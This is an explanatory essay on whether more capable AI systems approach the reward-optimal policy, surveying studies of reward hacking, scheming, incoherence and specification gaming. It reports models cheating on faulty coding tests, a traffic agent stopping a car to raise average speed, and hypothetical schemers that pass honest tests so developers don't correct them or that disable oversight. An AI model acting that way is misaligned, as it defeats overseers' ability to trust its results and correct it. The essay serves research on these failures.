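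In the coding example, where the tests are wrong in 10 tasks out of 100, several motives earn the same reward. Developers might try to distinguish these motives with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful.

| What the model wants | Reward in 100 tasks | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| To write correct programs | 90 | Declines |
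| Reward | 100 | Accepts |
| To keep its influence after training | 100 | Declines, so that developers don't correct it |
| As many paperclips as possible in the long run | 100 | Declines, for the same reason |
| To pass tests when coding and please raters in conversation | 100 | Depends on which motive the test triggers |

Only the motive that the developer intended loses reward, and it does so because the tests are faulty. With perfect tests, it would earn 100 like the others. An honest test can expose a reward-seeking model, but the most dangerous model in the table responds the same way as the honest model. If developers repeatedly discard models that fail such tests, they may favour schemers that can pass them.

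Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to reach the optimum. They compare training to Bayesian inference, where the result depends on both how likely each motive was at the start and how much reward it earns. Suppose the intended motive starts out 100 times as likely as reward-seeking, and each round of training multiplies each motive's probability by exp(average reward), as in the idealised updates described earlier. If the intended motive earns 0.9 on average and reward-seeking earns 1, the odds shift toward reward-seeking by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.11, per round, and reward-seeking becomes more likely than the intended motive after about 46 rounds. If the developer corrects most of the faulty tests, so that only one task in 1,000 is faulty, this takes about 4,600 rounds.

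Trained models can also miss a flaw that the optimal policy would exploit. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without picking up certain hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. A model might also try a crude hack early in training, get caught, and never discover a subtler version that would have worked.

#### Which motive is more likely?

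Since reward alone doesn't determine a model's motives, any prediction about them depends on inductive bias. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out each time that reward serves its distant aim, while a reward-seeker can skip that step. A mixture of narrow habits may be faster still, but it helps less in an unfamiliar task, so a wide variety of training tasks should favour more general motives. These considerations favour different motives, and nobody knows how much each matters in a large network.

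Cheating learned in training can stay within one kind of task or spread to others. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, trained by Anthropic researchers, that was motivated to hack its reward when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. According to InternetUA, however, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

The difference affects how a model behaves after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a competent reward-seeker has a reason to look for new ways to get reward as they become available, which could include manipulating people. A model that cheats out of a few narrow habits is unlikely to come up with such strategies. A schemer might stop cheating on its tasks and try to disable oversight instead.

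The same work warns that the selection model leaves out reflection. An AI model that can think about its aims, or pass notes to later copies of itself, might change its motives in ways that no training reward selected. If so, even an exact account of what earned reward in training would poorly predict its later behavior.

#### Telling the motives apart

A model's reasoning doesn't always reveal its motive. OpenAI's o3 reasoned about reward towards the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concludes that "we can't tell what it is", rejecting the common reaction that o3 merely wanted reward within the current task. A schemer would also think about reward, and a model might use the word only as shorthand for doing well.

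Researchers have therefore begun to test how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about its grader, the person or program that scores it. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. This includes models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it to protect some other aim. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that a reward-seeker and a model that pursues the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers train the model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that seeking reward conflicts with pursuing the intended objective.

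Suppose one copy of a model learns from such documents that the grader prefers short answers, and another learns that the grader prefers long ones. If their answers then differ in length, the model's beliefs about the grader are influencing its behaviour. This is more direct evidence than a cheating rate, because the researchers change the belief but not the task. It doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, since both have a reason to please the grader. A helpful model might also change its answers if it takes the grader's preferences as a sign of what users want.

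## Do more capable systems come closer to the optimum?

Many current models probably miss flaws in their rewards that an optimal policy would exploit, but later models may find them. If training keeps removing mistakes that reduce reward, predictions based on the optimal policy should become more accurate as systems improve. Turner and colleagues relied on this trend in expecting their conclusions about optimal policies to apply to learned ones.

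### Why the gap might close

The performance-difference lemma makes part of this argument exact, because it limits how often a policy with small regret can make serious mistakes in training. If regret falls from 0.1 to 0.001 of the best possible return, the maximum average rate of mistakes that lose half the return falls from one in five episodes to one in 500. As regret falls, the optimal policy therefore becomes a better guide to any behaviour that strongly affects the return in training. Developers strengthen this effect by discarding models that make serious mistakes.

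A more ambitious argument leaves out the training reward and starts from the idea that a capable agent will avoid dominated strategies, which leave it worse off than some available alternative whatever happens. Suppose a trader prefers silver to copper, tin to silver and copper to tin, and will pay £1 for each exchange. Starting with copper, the trader pays for silver, then tin, then copper, and ends up with the same metal and £3 less. A capable agent would presumably notice this and stop.

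Decision theorists have a theorem about agents whose preferences meet four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two options.
- Its preferences contain no cycles like the trader's.
- Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which one it prefers.
- No outcome is so bad that it rejects every gamble that risks it, however small the risk.

Any agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If violating any one of them led to a sure loss, capable agents would have a reason to meet all four.

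Nobody has shown that violating the last condition guarantees a loss. An agent that violates it might pay £1 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, which may only be unwise. A bigger problem is that finding every inconsistency in a large set of preferences takes computation that the agent could use for something more useful, and removing an inconsistency helps only if someone knows about it and can offer trades that exploit it. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even when every member is consistent, yet many such companies do well. Selection will probably remove the inconsistencies that others regularly exploit and leave many of the rest.

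An agent could be perfectly consistent and still be far from the optimum for its training reward. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a point for doing exactly that. This is true of a warehouse robot that always goes to the near shelf, and of one that circles forever. The argument from dominated strategies might show that a capable agent pursues something efficiently, but not what it pursues.

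### More capable agents with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of what happens as agents trained on flawed rewards become more capable. They designed nine such rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They also calculated how much of the reward the designer intended each agent earned. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less of the intended reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt.

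In one traffic task, a network controlled a car joining a motorway. The intended goal was short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks merged the car into the traffic, while larger ones stopped it before it could join. Suppose 20 cars travel at 100 km/h if nobody joins, and all 21 travel at 94 km/h if the car does. Stopping the car raises the average speed of all 21 from 94 to 95.2 km/h, but the stopped car never reaches its destination.

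The small networks behaved better because they fell short of the optimum for the reward they were given. Someone could have predicted the change by working out the optimal policy, but not by extrapolating from the small networks' behaviour.

The pattern didn't hold in Riverraid, where Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their ordinary game score rose too. A fall in intended reward also didn't always mean that an agent had moved closer to the optimum. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, the measured reward stayed about the same while the intended reward fell.

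#### Later tests on language models

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models hacked less. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward strongly favoured refusing and didn't check whether an answer was correct. A separate model judged 42.6 per cent of the smallest model's responses to be reward hacking, compared with 18.3 per cent of the largest model's. Even so, 54.9 per cent of the largest model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning.

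In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave models a reward of 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The optimal policy always gives that phrase, so its hacking rate on the same questions would not depend on model size. With the DAPO algorithm, the measured rate was 67.2 per cent at 2 billion parameters and 45.5 per cent at 8 billion, so at least one of the two models had not reached the optimum. With another algorithm, RLOO, the rate stayed at 67 to 68 per cent.

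The pattern from 2022 can also appear within a single model as it is trained for longer. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write code and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests that it could exploit. Its score on these tests rose to 86 per cent, while its score on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent after about 100 steps and then fell to 12 per cent.

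Before the model began to cheat regularly, at around step 164, it could already judge whether a program was correct, predict what the tests would accept and describe how to exploit the difference. When Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to the complete tests, its cheating rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent. When they brought back the flawed tests, regular cheating returned within 22 steps, so training on the complete tests had reduced the cheating without removing the ability.

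Greater capability makes cheating easier to discover, but whether it makes cheating more likely depends on the flaw in the reward. In the traffic task, stopping the car earned more than merging, so a better optimiser was more likely to stop. In the coding task, a correct program also passes the incomplete tests, so a model that can solve the problem can earn full reward without cheating, while a weaker model may have no other way to earn it.

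Comparisons between released models are harder to interpret. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from 92 to 1 per cent, so a change of prompt can outweigh differences in capability.

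Training after the base model stage also affects how often a model takes forbidden shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. The one trained mainly with reinforcement learning took such shortcuts in 13.9 per cent of runs, and the other in 0.6 per cent.

Reviewers have drawn opposite conclusions from such results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the risks grow directly with capability.

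The evidence favours the more cautious position of *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which infers no general effect of scale from comparisons between models because their training, prompts and tasks also differ.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system can fall short of the optimum by reliably pursuing the wrong goal or by failing in a different way each time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears about misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent", although humans, the most intelligent creatures we know, often undermine their own goals.

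Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and split the average error into a consistent part, the squared bias, and a part that varies between attempts, the variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. In coding tasks, for example, each attempt scores 1 on a test if the program passes and 0 if it fails. If a model passes with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p).

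| Attempts that fail | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 out of 10 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 2 out of 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

For a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. The model in the last row is the closest to the optimum and also the most incoherent, so a rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean the gap to the optimum is growing.

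#### Length, difficulty and size

The clearest finding is that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. Harder tasks usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because some questions may have several wrong answers that only a long argument can make plausible.

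Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Averaging several answers reduces the variance without changing the bias. With four attempts, a variance of 0.16 falls to 0.04. An agent acting in the world often can't use this remedy, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

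#### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment where the optimum is known exactly. They wrote a simple optimiser that moves a point downhill, in steps of fixed length, towards the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl that is much steeper in some directions than in others. They then trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate 20,000 of the optimiser's paths, and let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from new starting points.

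Larger networks followed the optimiser's path for longer, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. Because the networks always chose their most probable next token, the variance is between starting points, not between repeated attempts from the same one.

#### Criticism

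*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a very capable AI would pursue a wrong goal. It also notes that larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. Its main objection is that, under the paper's definition of incoherence, a superintelligence that dominated humanity could count as more incoherent than people.

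These objections are largely right about size and about extrapolating to superintelligence, but the finding about length is better supported. The researchers wrote in a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that failures on harder tasks are increasingly dominated by "incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". One of them agreed in reply to the criticism that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

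Hägele and colleagues also leave open the possibility that capable systems approach the optimum. They divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what the designers intended. They believe the objectives in their own tasks had no important flaws. Where an objective is flawed, they worry that greater capability will remove the other errors and leave that flaw as the main source of failure, as it was for the stopped car.

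### Familiar tasks and new ones

Even for one model, the gap from the optimum can differ enormously between tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted small grid games into text and gave them to language models without explaining the rules or the rewards. The table gives average scores in four games where the measured and intended rewards are the same. The best possible scores are estimates, which is why some results exceed them.

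| Game | Best score (estimate) | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | 45 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
| Whisky Gold | 45 | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Friend and Foe | 40 | 32.5 | 38.4 |
| Distributional Shift | 40 | −34.1 | −6.5 |

In the last game, the agent has to find its way past lava after the layout changes. GPT-5-mini sometimes succeeded, but in other episodes it misjudged its own position and moved into the lava. An average over the four games would have hidden this failure. Newer models may do better.

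A model can also exploit a flaw in the reward and still score far below the optimum. In a game called Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly instead of completing laps. It earned 9.4 of roughly 50 available points, while the Qwen model completed laps and earned 24.1.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on some of the games. The measured reward rose, but the intended reward didn't. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before trying safer ones. A capable starting model can therefore make exploration worse.

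People also give more capable systems harder work, so the gap to the optimum may not shrink on the tasks those systems actually do. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on 1 per cent of steps, so it completes a ten-step task about 90 per cent of the time. A successor that makes a tenth as many mistakes completes the same task about 99 per cent of the time. But if people use the successor for hundred-step tasks, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, as the old model did on ten-step tasks. Similarly, Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

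New abilities also let a system reach situations that weaker systems couldn't. A warehouse robot that learns to open doors can enter rooms that appeared in no training episode, and its low regret in training doesn't guarantee that it will act well there. Selection can't correct mistakes that never come up in training, which may be why KataGo became superhuman at Go while still misjudging rings of stones.

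### What would show the gap closing in general?

To better test whether more capable systems come closer to the optimum, researchers could train models of different sizes on the same objective and data, then measure their regret on tasks whose optimal return can be calculated. Regret would have to fall with size on kinds of task that the training data left out. A drop in average regret on familiar tasks wouldn't be enough, and neither would a drop in average pretraining loss, because nobody knows the lowest possible value of that loss.

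Regret would also have to fall in the worst cases. For each model, researchers could train an adversary to find the situations in which that model loses the most return, and give the adversary more compute as the models grow. If larger models had lower regret on average but their adversaries kept finding failures that lost just as much return, the gap would be closing only in the situations that training had covered.

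A behavioural test requires predictions made before the models are trained. Researchers could work out what the optimal policy does in situations where the reward conflicts with the intended task, and predict that the trained models will do the same. If those predictions were more accurate for larger models, across many tasks and several training methods, that would be strong evidence for reasoning from the optimum. Outsiders can't run this test on most commercial models, because they don't know which behaviour the training rewarded.
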